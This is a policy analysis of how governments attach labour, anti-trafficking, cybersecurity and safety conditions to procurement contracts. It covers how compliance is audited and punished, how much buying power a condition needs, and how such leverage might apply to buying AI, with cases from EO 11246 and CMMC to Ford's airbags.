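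President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the detailed rules, effective 26 October 2026.

The department argued that the rules could not outlive the order they implemented. It also called substantial portions of them unconstitutional, inconsistent with civil rights statutes and unsupported by any clear grant of authority from Congress, according to ASE's *It's Official No More Executive Order 11246 AAPs* (2026). Critics of affirmative action have long argued that an employer with a numerical goal for each race will start choosing people by race to meet it.

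Supporters reply that the order never required preferences or quotas, as the National Partnership for Women & Families, Equal Rights Advocates and The 75 Million Project argue in *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026). Evidence that firms rarely met their goals in the 1970s suggests they did not treat them as quotas. Some employers may still have favoured applicants because of race, which workforce totals cannot reveal.

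A later president could sign a new order, but that president's successor could revoke it, so the same groups want Congress to write the duties into statute. Contractors' duties towards veterans and workers with disabilities survived the revocation because statutes require them.

The government has also used the same contractual tools for nearly the opposite purpose. In March 2026 Trump ordered agencies to add a contract clause against what the order calls "racially discriminatory DEI activities", meaning certain diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. According to Mondaq's *EO 14398 Imposes New DEI-Related Contract Clauses, Audit Rights and FCA Risks*, contractors must answer agencies' requests for information, report certain conduct by subcontractors and include the clause in their subcontracts. Contractors that break the clause risk contract termination and debarment.

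The new clause also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This exposes a contractor to the False Claims Act, a fraud law under which it can owe three times the government's loss. A federal judge declined in October 2026 to block the administration's effort (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*, Reuters). A company that wrote affirmative action plans for decades to keep its federal contracts may now have to check whether any of its diversity programmes put those contracts at risk.

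### The American clause against trafficking

The US government's clause against human trafficking has a firmer legal basis because Congress wrote its main bans into statute and in 2013 added a requirement for compliance plans. The clause is number 52.222-50 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Officials can shorten or rearrange it when they rewrite the rulebook, but they cannot repeal the duties set by statute.

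The clause grew out of abuses on overseas contracts, including those for American military bases. A cook from Nepal might borrow heavily to pay a recruiter for a job on a base, then find that the job paid less than promised and that the employer had taken his passport. He could not easily leave, because he still owed the money.

The clause bans forced labour and the practices that trap workers in it. Contractors may not take workers' identity papers, mislead them about the job or charge them recruitment fees. In many cases they must pay for a foreign worker's journey home. A contractor that receives credible information about a violation must tell the government immediately. Penalties range from removal of an employee from the contract to withheld payment, termination and debarment.

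These bans apply to every federal contract and to all subcontractors. Contractors must write a compliance plan only for work performed or goods acquired outside the United States above a threshold that began at $500,000, and commercial goods sold off the shelf are exempt. The plan must give workers a way to report abuse without retaliation and explain how the contractor will recruit, pay and house them and how it will monitor its subcontractors. The contractor must certify before the award, and every year afterwards, that it has such a plan and has looked for violations.

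The exemption for off-the-shelf goods makes the clause much weaker in manufacturing. An agency can ask for a plan from a firm it hires to run a canteen in Kuwait, but generally not from a supplier of standard laptops, even though workers in electronics factories often pay recruitment fees too.

Government auditors have found weak enforcement even where the clause applies in full. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies had not defined "recruitment fee", so contractors and officials could disagree about which payments broke the rules. The government added a definition to the regulation at the end of 2018. In 2021 the office found that some Defense Department contracting officers did not understand their duty to oversee contractors' compliance with the trafficking rules. It also found that the department did not reliably report its investigations, which meant a buyer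 could award a new contract without learning about the supplier's record.

No study comparable to those on equal employment shows whether the clause reduced trafficking. Employers must report the race of their staff, but nobody keeps an annual count of confiscated passports, and workers in debt have good reason not to report abuse.

### Surgical instruments for Swedish hospitals

Sweden's regions run most of the country's hospitals and buy large quantities of surgical instruments, many of which come from around Sialkot in Pakistan. In 2007 Swedwatch, a Swedish organisation that investigates companies' conduct abroad, reported child labour and dangerous conditions in the industry. The regions had been buying the instruments without asking how they were made.

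The regions responded with a shared code of conduct for suppliers, based on the ILO's core conventions, the rights of the child and the labour law of the producing country. They added it to their contracts as a performance clause and divided the follow-up work among themselves, so that a supplier to several regions would have to answer only one set of questions. Suppliers had to show that they had procedures for finding and correcting problems in their supply chains.

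In a follow-up investigation published in 2015, Swedwatch reported better working conditions at manufacturers that supplied Sweden but serious problems among their subcontractors. Small workshops in Sialkot do much of the grinding and polishing, and a hospital's supplier may not know which workshop handled a particular pair of scissors. The workers who benefited were mainly in the larger factories, where inspectors could find them.

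Besides the Swedish contracts, these manufacturers faced pressure from Britain, where doctors had campaigned over the same industry and parts of the National Health Service had begun to ask suppliers about labour conditions. The timing suggests that the buyers' demands helped, but Swedwatch had no comparison group of factories whose customers made no such demands.

### Recruitment fees at Cal-Comp

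Universities and other public buyers in several European countries pay membership fees to Electronics Watch, which monitors electronics factories on their collective behalf and gives them model contract terms. The Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium was meant to pool monitoring in much the same way for clothing.

Under the model terms, the company that sells the computers must help identify the factories that made them, press the manufacturers to give monitors access, and work to correct any violations. Most sellers are distributors with little power over a factory, so the terms mainly require effort and cooperation. A seller breaks them if it does nothing. Local labour groups do much of the monitoring and talk to workers away from the factory.

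One of these investigations concerned Cal-Comp, a manufacturer in Thailand that made products for international electronics brands. Workers from Myanmar had paid recruiters and officials far more than the legal cost of getting their jobs, and many had gone into debt. Electronics Watch and its local partner documented the payments, and public buyers raised the findings with their suppliers, who could take them to the brands. In 2019 Cal-Comp began repaying its migrant workers.

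Public buyers were only partly responsible for the repayments, because the brands also belonged to an industry association under whose code workers should not pay for their jobs. Cal-Comp had much more to lose from the brands than from any university. The buyers probably contributed most by paying for an investigation that was still needed despite the brands' own audits, and by continuing to ask about it until the workers were repaid.

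### The EU due diligence directive

European buyers had hoped the EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence would help them. Under the directive, public regulators would check how large companies deal with human rights abuses in their supply chains. It allows but does not require buyers to reward companies that comply.

In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Few of the distributors that sell forceps to hospitals or laptops to universities are close to that size, so public buyers will still rely mainly on contracts to ask them about the factories that make their goods.

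## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

Once a condition is in a contract, the buyer needs a way to check whether the supplier meets it. The buyer can take the supplier's word, accept a label or certificate, rely on an audit the supplier pays for, or send an independent monitor who answers to the buyer or to the workers.

| Method | Who pays | What the checker sees | How suppliers evade it | Cost |
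|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | Supplier | Whatever the supplier chooses to look at | Claiming more than they have done | Lowest, mostly staff time |
| Label or certificate | Supplier, through fees | A product or site when the certifier visits | Preparing for the visit, then relaxing | Fees, shared across all customers |
| Supplier-paid audit | Supplier | One site for a day or two, with its records | Coached workers, false payrolls, hidden subcontractors, lenient auditors | Moderate per visit, but customers may each want their own |
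| Independent monitor | Buyers, often jointly | A few sites in depth, with interviews elsewhere | Refusing access or concealing factories | Highest per site |

A distributor may sincerely but wrongly declare that its factories obey the law. A certificate adds an outsider's opinion at almost no cost to the buyer, but that opinion can become outdated or be wrong from the start. In August 2012 an Italian company certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a widely used standard for working conditions. About three weeks later a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked doors and barred windows.

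### Who pays the auditor

Auditors paid by the supplier have a reason to be lenient, because strict ones may not be hired again. Short, Toffel and Hugill looked for this effect in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), using nearly 17,000 audits that one company carried out in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company's auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory was paying for the audit. They also recorded fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

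The factories that paid for their own audits might simply have been better ones. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) addresses that problem with an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

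The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered compared with the repeat measurements. Anyone with the right instrument can also repeat a smoke measurement, but a worker coached by a manager may give every visitor the same answer.

Coaching and false records are common in labour audits. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, examined more than 40,000 audits from 2011 to 2017 for *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021). About 45% of them relied on falsified or otherwise unreliable information. This makes even a rising score hard to interpret, because the factory may have become better at falsifying its records. Kuruvilla also found that conditions had improved only slowly and unevenly after two decades of company codes and inspections.

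American universities have used two rival bodies, the Fair Labor Association and the Worker Rights Consortium, to check the factories that make their branded clothes. *Pitt and the Worker Rights Consortium* (Wooley, 2013) compares them on behalf of a student group that wanted the University of Pittsburgh to join the Consortium. The Fair Labor Association accepted money from the brands it monitored, and brands held a third of its board seats. For-profit companies carried out about two-thirds of its external audits in 2011. Inspections usually took a day or two, and inspectors did not have to interview anyone away from the factory. The Association did not publish the factory's name, so nobody else could check the findings. Brands could also veto investigations prompted by outsiders' complaints.

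The Worker Rights Consortium took no money from brands. When two factories in Honduras, Hugger and Visiontex, closed in 2009 without paying workers the severance they were owed, Nike argued that university rules did not apply because the factories had made no university clothing. The Consortium's investigators found that the factories had made university clothing, and Nike eventually paid. Wooley chose cases that favour the Consortium, so they are weak evidence of how often each body gets things right. The Association also commissioned many more audits a year than the Consortium did.

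The main weakness of independent monitors is their uneven coverage. They can learn a great deal about a dozen factories without visiting hundreds of others, and their inspections end when funding runs out, as San Francisco's did. Sharing a monitor, as members of Electronics Watch do, spreads the cost but still leaves most factories unvisited.

### Cybersecurity at American defence contractors

The Pentagon has tried several of these methods in turn. Its suppliers store information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings for weapons, officially called "controlled unclassified information". Since the end of 2017, suppliers that hold it have had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cover matters such as who can log in, how the firm records activity on its network and what it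 does after an attack. Suppliers must also pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle the same information.

This condition applies to the supplier's own computers rather than the goods it delivers, so it is a closer match for protecting AI model weights than a wage clause is. It may not cover the whole company, though. According to *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* by BDO, an accounting firm that advises contractors, many firms can build a separate secure system for defence work and leave their commercial networks out of it.

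At first the Pentagon relied on suppliers' own declarations of compliance, but *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024) cites evidence that many suppliers fell short. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the required protections, including some of the most basic. A 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers that year, 70% claimed to comply but only 13% met the minimum. The 13% figure deserves some caution because CyberSheath, which sells help with compliance, commissioned the survey, but the official audits also found poor compliance.

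By 2022 the Pentagon was already trying to move away from declarations. In 2020, in response to the 2019 findings, it had set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The current version adds no new security requirements at its two lower levels and is meant to make firms prove that they meet the existing ones. The first version would have sent outside assessors to most suppliers. Firms objected to the cost and paperwork. Frank Kendall, later Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would decide who could bid for a government contract, which he considered the government's job. According to Schoemaker, the Pentagon then cut the number of suppliers facing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

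The revised programme has three levels, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended most of the outside checking before it became compulsory:

| Level | Security requirements | Who was to check | Who checks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic contract information | 15 | The firm, every year | The firm, every year |
| 2: sensitive information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years, for most firms | The firm, every three years |
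| 3: the most critical sensitive information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | No new contract may require this level |

Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts in November 2025. Outside certification was due to follow on 10 November 2026, and government assessment at Level 3 a year later. According to *About CMMC* on the Pentagon's website, the department still carries out some government-led assessments during the suspension, and firms at Levels 1 and 2 must confirm every year that they comply.

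### Was outside certification too expensive?

According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, officials gave two main reasons for the suspension. The later stages could have cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year, and only about 100 approved assessors were available for more than 100,000 companies.

The shortage of assessors was serious even on lower estimates of demand. The Pentagon expected about 35% of its suppliers to need outside certification, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). It has roughly 200,000 suppliers, so about 70,000 would need certification. If each needed an assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete more than 230 a year, or about one every working day. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026) criticised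 the Pentagon for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

The argument about cost is weaker, because it combines the cost of meeting the security requirements with the cost of proving compliance. The Pentagon estimated that an assessment cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Schoemaker puts the average yearly cost at about $14,300 for self-assessment and about $37,000 for outside certification, a difference of $22,700, which is a lot of money for a small machine shop. But when the Pentagon asked firms what was expensive, many named software licences, specialised systems and documentation, according to *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems that summarises a Federal News Network investigation. Contracts had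 required much of that spending since 2017, so suspending the assessments saves a firm those costs only if it was not going to meet the requirements.

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports a better objection from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, that an assessment describes a firm's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. Davies also complained that CMMC did not cover the machinery on production lines. But both objections are reasons to check more often and more widely, and self-assessment every three years does neither.

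The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, disagrees with the suspension. It told the Pentagon that nothing can replace outside verification and that self-assessment had already failed. It has an obvious interest in keeping outside assessments, but the audits since 2019 support its claim that self-assessment failed. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, also argued against loosening the standard. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's consultation supported the pause, but many came from the companies facing inspection. By late October, a task force had suggested clearer guidance, credit for work done under other security standards and perhaps a narrower restart of outside certification. Hive Systems reports that the Pentagon had approved none of this.

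Outside audits are more workable in American cloud computing. Under the FedRAMP programme, an outside auditor examines one cloud service and reports to the company and the government, and officials decide whether agencies may use the service. Schoemaker says FedRAMP is more widely accepted because it involves fewer audits and the government keeps the final decision. A few hundred cloud services are also much easier to inspect than the offices of 70,000 manufacturers.

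### Suing over a false declaration

A signed self-assessment is a statement to the government, so a firm that knowingly lies in one to get paid can be sued under the False Claims Act. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, guidance for contractors in North Carolina, notes that enforcement depends more on the accuracy of these statements now that outside certification is on hold.

In January 2021, for example, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, usually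 between 15% and 30%, so an employee who knows the true score has a financial reason to report it.

This makes up for some of the weakness of declarations, at no cost to honest firms. But the government must show that the firm knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A small firm that misunderstands the requirements may therefore be insecure for years without committing fraud. The law also depends on someone inside the firm reporting the problem. The Justice Department has settled only a small number of these cybersecurity cases since it began a campaign on them in 2021.

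### From a corrective plan to debarment

Buyers who find a breach can choose from penalties of increasing severity. The mildest is a corrective plan, which lists the failings and sets dates for fixing them. Under CMMC, a firm that scores at least 88 out of 110 at Level 2 can win a contract with such a plan if the remaining gaps are minor, but it must close them within 180 days. The next is to withhold payment until the supplier complies. American agencies can also suspend a firm, which bars it from new contracts during an investigation. Buyers can also terminate the current contract or debar the firm from future ones, usually for up to three years.

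The most severe penalty is not always the best deterrent. A supplier that cares only about money will compare the cost of complying with the penalty it can expect:

**Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the buyer acts × size of the penalty**

Suppose compliance costs a firm $60,000 and the buyer detects one breach in five. Debarment would cost the firm $10 million, but the buyer would impose it in only one detected case out of 100 because it needs the firm's products. The expected penalty is therefore $20,000, so the firm saves money by breaking the rule. If the buyer instead withheld $500,000 in nine detected cases out of ten, the expected penalty would be $90,000 and the firm would save money by complying.

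Buyers hesitate to impose severe penalties because these hurt them too. San Francisco exempted its uniform suppliers because its police officers still needed uniforms. The Pentagon faced a similar problem on a larger scale, since firms without the required certificate could not receive contracts. Michael Duffey, its acquisition chief, defended the suspension by saying it would keep companies in the defence industry "at a time when we need them most". A buyer that depends on its suppliers needs penalties it can impose while still buying from them.

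Evidence from Gap, the American clothing company, suggests that suppliers respond when a penalty becomes believable. Gap graded its supplier factories on working conditions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (2020), Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories that barely failed with ones that barely passed, since the two groups should have been alike in most other ways. At first, a failing grade led to no detectable improvement. After Gap began considering the grades when placing orders, the factories that barely failed improved more than those that barely passed. The grades came from Gap's own programme, so some of the improvement may have been in how factories handled inspections. Gap was also a large customer, and the same threat from a single city would have worried factory managers much less.

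Punishing a supplier can harm the workers whom the condition protects. If a buyer cancels an order because a factory underpays its staff, the factory may dismiss some of them. Workers who expect this have a reason to tell inspectors that everything is fine, so a buyer that cancels too readily may learn less about the next breach. Withholding payment poses a similar but milder risk unless the buyer passes the money to the workers, as the ILO's 1949 convention allows.

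Ending a contract makes more sense when the workers have already lost their jobs and the supplier can win the business back by remedying the harm. Russell, an American clothing brand, closed its Jerzees de Honduras factory after the workers formed a union. The Worker Rights Consortium investigated, and dozens of universities cut ties with the company. Russell then negotiated with the union, with the Consortium as mediator, and opened a new factory in Honduras.

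## How much buying power a condition needs

Gap's factories improved once a bad grade could cost them orders, but Gap was a large customer. A simple model of the supplier's decision helps show how large a buyer has to be. The supplier accepts a condition if:

**Profit from the contract + gain with other customers ≥ cost of complying**

The gain might come from new customers who value the change. It can also be negative, for example if the change makes the product slower or more expensive for everyone else.

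A supplier can often comply in two ways. It can make a separate version for the government and leave the rest of its business alone, or it can change the whole company. It can also walk away:

| Choice | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|
| Decline the contract | Nothing gained or lost |
| Make a separate version | Contract profit − cost of the separate version |
| Change the whole company | Contract profit + gain with other customers − cost of the company-wide change |

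The contract profit is the same in the last two rows, so a more profitable contract makes the supplier more willing to comply but no more willing to change the whole company. The supplier will change the whole company only if doing so costs less than making a separate version, after subtracting any gain from other customers. A larger order can make the company-wide change more likely, because if a separate version costs extra on every unit, its total cost rises as the government buys more.

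Where the law allows, a buyer can apply the condition to the whole company, so that a supplier can't comply just by making a separate version. The contract must then be worth enough to cover the cost of a much bigger change, and a small buyer may get no bids.

### A city buying uniforms

San Francisco's police contract with Galls was worth $596,000 a year. Suppose the vendor, the brand and the factory are one firm that makes a 10% profit on the contract, or about $60,000. Suppose also that the uniforms come from a factory like Dong Thanh in Vietnam, with 226 workers who each earn about $1.10 an hour less than the city's standard. If they work 48 hours a week all year, raising everyone's pay to the standard would cost about $620,000, more than the city's whole order. If the city's uniforms take up 5% of the factory's hours, raising pay for those hours alone would cost about $31,000, about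 half the profit.

The firm would make a profit of $29,000 if it raised wages only for the hours spent on the city's uniforms, but would lose $560,000 if it raised them across the company. The factory could hardly limit the raise to those hours, so the firm can either turn down the contract or sign it and keep paying less than the standard.

If eleven cities pooled orders of the same size, they would bring in about $656,000 in profit, enough to cover the raise for the whole factory. If the cities paid for the raise instead, San Francisco alone would have to double its spending on uniforms, but eleven cities together would pay less than 10% more. However, all eleven would have to buy from the same factory, and their orders would take up more than half of its capacity.

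### A government buying AI

Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, so it is worth at most $100 million a year on average.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Pentagon's award, even at its ceiling, would be about 0.15% of that. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the award would have been 1.8%.

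Anthropic's own estimates of its government business are a little higher. In March 2026 court filings, executives put recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million a year. They expected more than $500 million from the whole public sector, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

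Federal agencies together had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Brookings, a research institute, gives the same figure and puts the contracts' potential value at $91.8 billion, nearly all of it for the Defense Department. (The two disagree about 2024, but only IBM's figure of $675 million fits the 966% growth that both report.)

| Government business | Amount a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate ($68 billion a year) |
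|---|---|---|
| Pentagon award of 2025, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.15% |
| Defense Department contracts, as Anthropic expected in March 2026 | $150 million | 0.2% |
| Whole public sector, as Anthropic expected in March 2026 | $500 million | 0.7% |
| All federal AI commitments, to every supplier | $7.2 billion | 11% |

The last row far overstates any real share because it counts money for every AI supplier as Anthropic's. The two middle rows compare forecasts from March with revenue from the summer. Expected public-sector business was 2.6% of annualized first-quarter revenue, which was about $4.8 billion for the quarter. The Pentagon's current share of other developers' revenue is also unknown, because officials did not disclose the value of the agreements they signed with eight companies in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks*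 (2026).

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, a contract worth $100 million a year yields $15 million. If the Pentagon asked for extra tests of the version it uses, at a cost of $5 million a year, a developer in Anthropic's position would accept.

Suppose the Pentagon asks the developer to hold back every new model from all customers for a month of outside testing. Assume that the developer releases one model a year and that the delay costs it 1% of a month's revenue, without reducing its expenses. It would lose about $57 million, more than it would earn from the contract, so it would turn the contract down. If every public customer asked for the same delay, their $500 million of business would yield $75 million in profit, and the developer would accept. But if the delay cost 2% of a month's revenue, the loss would exceed the profit from the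 whole public sector, and the developer would refuse. The percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

### What adds to a buyer's influence

Governments can pool their purchases without signing a joint contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, runs USAi, a platform through which other agencies use AI models. In February 2026, the GSA suspended all of Anthropic's models on USAi on the president's instructions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier that might lose every agency at once has more reason to accept the government's conditions than one that negotiates with each agency separately, but a bad decision also affects every agency just as quickly.

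Shared standards help too, because a developer can show one test report to every government that accepts it, and to private customers as well.

A government also controls access to markets. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received the clearance it needed to support classified projects. A company that breaches a condition attached to its clearance risks losing every later contract that requires one, including work for defence contractors, so such a condition can influence the company more than a condition on any single contract.

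Reputation can matter even more. The Pentagon took measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Anthropic's executives said these measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. That is more than ten times the Defense Department business directly at stake. The executives said one customer had paused a $15 million contract and another had halved a $10 million one. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company also warns in its share prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections.

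These are a litigant's estimates of its own losses, and the company's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. But a court had blocked most of the measures in late March, so the growth does not prove the fears were exaggerated. The measures also banned defence contractors from dealing with the company, which goes well beyond declining to renew a contract. Anthropic refused the terms anyway, saying the limits were essential to its purpose, and the model does not account for motives of that kind.

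The cost structure of AI should make it easier for a buyer to get a company-wide change. Training a model is expensive but copying it is cheap, so a developer that has paid for a safer training method can use it for every customer at little extra cost. Better protection for the servers that hold a model's weights would presumably also benefit every customer who uses the model.

Other features of AI are easy to change for the government alone. Anthropic makes a version for national security users, Claude Gov, which has more limited monitoring than the commercial version and, early in 2026, had a usage policy with fewer restrictions. A developer could just as easily give the government a stricter policy and leave the commercial one unchanged. Buyers who want to influence more than the government version would therefore do better to set conditions on training or security than on usage rules.

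### What weakens it

A buyer that depends on one supplier cannot credibly threaten to leave. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and had said it would no longer rely on a single provider. By then, eight other companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

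A government can replace a supplier that refuses a condition only if another supplier accepts it. Few companies can train a frontier model. If all of them refuse, the government must drop the condition or do without, as San Francisco found with its uniform suppliers.

Very low prices pose a different problem. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US agencies for a nominal $1. A supplier makes no profit on such a contract, so it needs another reason to accept a condition, such as the hope that officials will get used to the product and pay for it later. That hope may be a strong incentive, but withholding part of a $1 payment would not be an effective penalty.

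A price can also be too low to attract bidders. In the 1960s US law capped the price of ordinary government sedans at $1,500, while slightly larger cars sold to dealers for more than $1,900. Only American Motors bid for an order of 3,177 cars, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, though the GSA usually received three or four bids.

### Five thousand cars with airbags

General Motors sold some cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped. In the early 1980s, the GSA decided to order airbags for part of its fleet. General Motors opposed the requirement, and only Ford bid. The GSA and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags from the 1985 model year, and the Defense Department bought 300 more. In 1987, the GSA ordered another 1,500 airbag-equipped sedans for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars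 Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

Americans bought more than 10 million cars a year, so the first order was less than 0.05% of the market. The profit on it could hardly have paid for developing an airbag from nothing. But Ford already had several key components from an experimental programme in 1981, according to the technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. Ford could also sell the system to other fleets, and the insurer Travelers ordered 600 of the cars. At first, Ford offered the airbag in a separate version for fleet buyers rather than fitting it to every Tempo.

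The purchase also produced evidence about the reliability of airbags. NHTSA counted 167 crashes in which airbags deployed across the government-supported fleets, which included 539 police cars with retrofitted airbags. It knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed, and of only two that had deployed without a crash, injuring nobody. This was reassuring, but the sample was so small that the true failure rate could still have been nearly 2%.

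The projects were meant both to gather such evidence and to create demand for airbags. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that NHTSA could run them as research and encourage other fleet owners to order airbags.

Ford also faced new regulation. On 11 July 1984, before Ford delivered the cars, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole required carmakers to fit driver's airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Ford had reason to expect such a rule even earlier, because in 1983 the Supreme Court had overturned the government's cancellation of a previous one. The purchase order probably gave Ford, among other benefits, a head start on meeting the rule.

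The rule let carmakers install belts instead of airbags, so it does not fully explain why they chose airbags. Chrysler was making driver's airbags standard on six car lines by July 1988, ahead of the federal deadline, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). Campaigners credited the competition that the GSA's order had started, but private buyers had been paying for airbags too. Around 1986 the same campaigners expected 100,000 cars with airbags to be on American roads by the end of the year. Most would be recent Mercedes models, and only about 9,000 would be Tempos or Topazes, the Tempo's sister model.

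The government's order very likely brought Ford's airbag to market sooner. The case that it also made airbags standard is much weaker, because every carmaker faced the 1984 rule and few took part in the government's purchase.

### One watt on standby

In July 2001 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to buy electronic products that use no more than one watt on standby. If no such product existed, they had to buy the one with the lowest standby power. The order applied only where compliance was practicable and cost-effective over the product's life, according to the International Energy Agency's *Requirements for Energy Efficiency and Standby Power*.

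Few shoppers would have asked for low standby power. The *Federal Requirements and Acquisition Guidance for Low Standby Power Products* assumes 6,000 hours on standby and a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under those assumptions, a device that uses one watt instead of five saves its owner $2.16. Manufacturers also seldom published standby figures.

The model suggests that the order would also affect manufacturers that did not sell to the government, although Electronic Design's *Can We Really Achieve Low Standby Power?* predicted no impact on them. A separate government printer needs its own testing, production run and stock, which can easily cost more than putting a better power chip in every printer. Electronic Design expected the order to affect chipmakers most, and a chipmaker can sell an improved chip to any manufacturer.

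The order's best-documented effect was that federal energy officials asked manufacturers how much power their products used and published the figures, because agencies needed them to comply. A comment in Route Fifty's *As promised, Bush orders less standby power use* (2001) also credited the president with drawing manufacturers' attention to the problem.

The evidence that the order changed designs is weaker. Officials relaxed the one-watt limit for some kinds of product because too few models met it. For others, agencies could comply by buying models that already used one watt or less, so manufacturers didn't have to change their designs.

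Manufacturers also had other reasons to cut standby power. The International Energy Agency had proposed a worldwide one-watt target in 1999, and from 2010 EU law limited most household and office devices to one or two watts on standby. A company that sold the same printer in Europe and America then had to meet the limit regardless of what federal agencies bought. The American order may have given manufacturers an earlier start, but nobody can tell how much power it saved outside government offices without comparing the products agencies bought with similar ones they did not.

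## How far American law lets a buyer reach into a supplier's conduct

The government may lack the legal power to set a condition even if a supplier would accept it. EU law requires a condition to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, but American law has no single rule of that kind. American courts start from the principle that nobody has a right to a government contract, so a government can choose its suppliers and terms much as a private customer can. They are stricter when a government uses its purchases to regulate, that is, to control how companies behave outside the contract.

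The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the difference with taxis in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), known as the Boston Harbor case. Los Angeles had once made renewal of a taxi company's licence conditional on the company settling a strike, which federal labour law did not allow. But if the city had hired the taxis to transport its own staff and the strike had interrupted the service, it might have been free to warn the company that it would hire someone else.

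### Wisconsin's blacklist and Boston's harbour

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. States have often argued that preemption should not apply when they are only deciding how to spend their own money.

Wisconsin made that argument for a law that took effect in 1980. The state stopped buying for three years from any firm that had broken the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, in three separate cases within five years. In 1982 it barred Gould Inc., an Illinois company, for violations at divisions that were all outside Wisconsin and that Gould no longer owned. Wisconsin also refused to buy other firms' products if they contained Gould components.

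In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Wisconsin law that used the state's spending power to penalize violations of the federal labour act. Congress had already chosen the penalties and put a federal board in charge of enforcement, and Wisconsin was adding a penalty of its own. The state had conceded that it wanted to deter violations. The Court called the scheme "tantamount to regulation" and gave no weight to the fact that Wisconsin was acting through its spending.

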